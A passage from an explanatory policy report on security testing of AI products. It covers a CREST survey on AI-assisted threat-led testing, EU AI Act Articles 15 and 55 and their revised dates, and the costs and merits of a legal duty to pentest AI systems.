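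When asked which uses of AI most clearly need a client's explicit approval, 92% of respondents named sending client information to an outside AI service and 62% named autonomous testing. The other 38% would not necessarily run an autonomous agent without asking, since some may never have considered using one.

CREST's research also raises doubts about what an AI-assisted test proves. A threat-led test is supposed to imitate particular attackers, but a model may produce generic behaviour. A bank might then learn that it can stop an average criminal, but not whether it can stop a particular group that robs banks. Of the providers that use AI to imitate attackers, 86% report better accuracy and realism, but they are judging their own work.

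Requiring human approval can also distort the result. Suppose a real attacker needs 10 minutes to get from one computer to the next, and the defenders need 20 minutes to isolate the first, so the attacker gets through. If an AI agent in a test has to wait 15 minutes for permission before starting the same move, the defenders stop it, and the bank's response looks better than it is. CREST recommends recording such changes to the test and considering how they affect the conclusions.

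CREST stands to benefit from these doubts because it accredits companies that promise properly supervised testing. It also announces on its website forthcoming standards for security testing of AI and for using AI in threat-led tests. But the example of the delay doesn't depend on CREST's survey, and a bank could check its own test records for the problem.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control access to essential services, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The paragraph on attacks, as reproduced by the German data-protection company DATUREX, requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against tampering with training data, inputs designed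 to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information.

These are requirements for the finished system, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe a pentest, a minimum number of days or a qualified tester. A developer will probably need tests to show that the system complies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from a German research institute, lists completed robustness test reports as evidence, but software could produce such a report.

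Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It comes closer to requiring red-teaming, because these developers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Article 55 doesn't require human testers either, so an automated attacker like OpenAI's GPT-Red could do at least some of the testing. It also concerns the model and its developer, so if a shop builds a refund assistant on a tested model, it doesn't oblige anyone to check whether the assistant pays out money it shouldn't. Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the assistant either, since handling small refunds is not among the high-risk uses.

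Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days earlier. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, dates the amending law's entry into force to 27 July. The new dates appear in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from another law firm:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 15, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
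| Article 15, AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The postponement did not affect Article 55. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported in May that the political agreement left the enforcement date unchanged. So in December 2026, developers of the most capable models must already test them, while companies that make high-risk products with those models have at least another year before Article 15 applies.

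### Should AI products have a similar duty?

The best argument for a legal duty to test is that a company doesn't bear all the harm when its AI product fails. If an attacker gets medical records out of a hospital's AI assistant, the patients suffer even if the supplier loses little money. The supplier therefore has too little reason to pay for testing, and a larger security budget would not change that. The duty would also help where nobody inside a firm is clearly responsible for commissioning tests.

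There is less evidence that requiring financial firms to hire human red teams makes them safer. The detailed rules took effect only in July 2025, so few firms have probably completed a full testing cycle under them. A convincing study would compare the number of serious intrusions at similar firms just above and just below the selection thresholds.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Suppose the minimum team of three testers works full-time for 12 weeks and two intelligence specialists work for four. At the $250 an hour assumed for consultants in the previous section, the testers would cost $360,000 and the specialists $80,000. Spread over three years, the $440,000 total is about $147,000 a year, close to the $160,000 a year for quarterly two-person tests of one AI product. The total excludes planning, reports and the firm's own staff. A software company with 20 employees probably can't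 afford this, although a large bank can.

The supply of testers is harder to judge. If 1,000 AI products each needed the minimum three-person test every three years, the work would occupy about 280 testers full-time. That is more than half the size of Cobalt's network, and many experienced testers know little about language models. The finance rules already let a firm that can't find fully qualified testers hire others if it manages the extra risk. If lawmakers quickly introduced a broad duty to test AI products, that exception could become normal practice.

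Firms may also do the minimum needed to comply. RegTech Analyst's *Why penetration testing must go beyond compliance* presents the view of ACA Group, a compliance consultancy, that pentesting was long little more than a "box-ticking exercise". Cobalt's survey also found that firms that tested mainly for compliance repaired critical flaws more slowly. DORA reduces this problem by requiring a plan that gives the cause of each finding, the proposed repair and who is responsible for it. The authority sees the plan, so the firm can't simply file the test report and ignore the findings. A duty to test AI products without a similar follow-up would mostly add to the list of unfixed flaws.

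The objection about model updates is the most serious for AI. If a supplier changes its model every three months, a product tested every three years will run on about a dozen versions between tests. Kaplan's *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI* argues that even "we tested that system last quarter" is no longer reassuring. As Synack's chief executive, Kaplan gains from more frequent testing, but the basic point is right. A model update can make a list of successful prompts useless, though a finding about how long staff take to notice missing money would still hold.

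Lawmakers could address this by requiring tests when software changes as well as at fixed intervals. DORA already does so for central securities depositories and central counterparties, which must check for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy software that supports a critical function. For AI products, lawmakers could require a scan after every model update and a human-led pentest after any change that gives the product access to new data or new powers, such as permission to pay refunds.

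A duty of this kind would make sense for high-risk systems and for AI agents that can move large sums or reach sensitive records. A two-week pentest by two people costs about $40,000, less than a tenth as much as the threat-led test, and is more likely to examine the AI itself. Full threat-led tests are better kept for firms whose failure would harm many others, with the AI system named as one of the targets.
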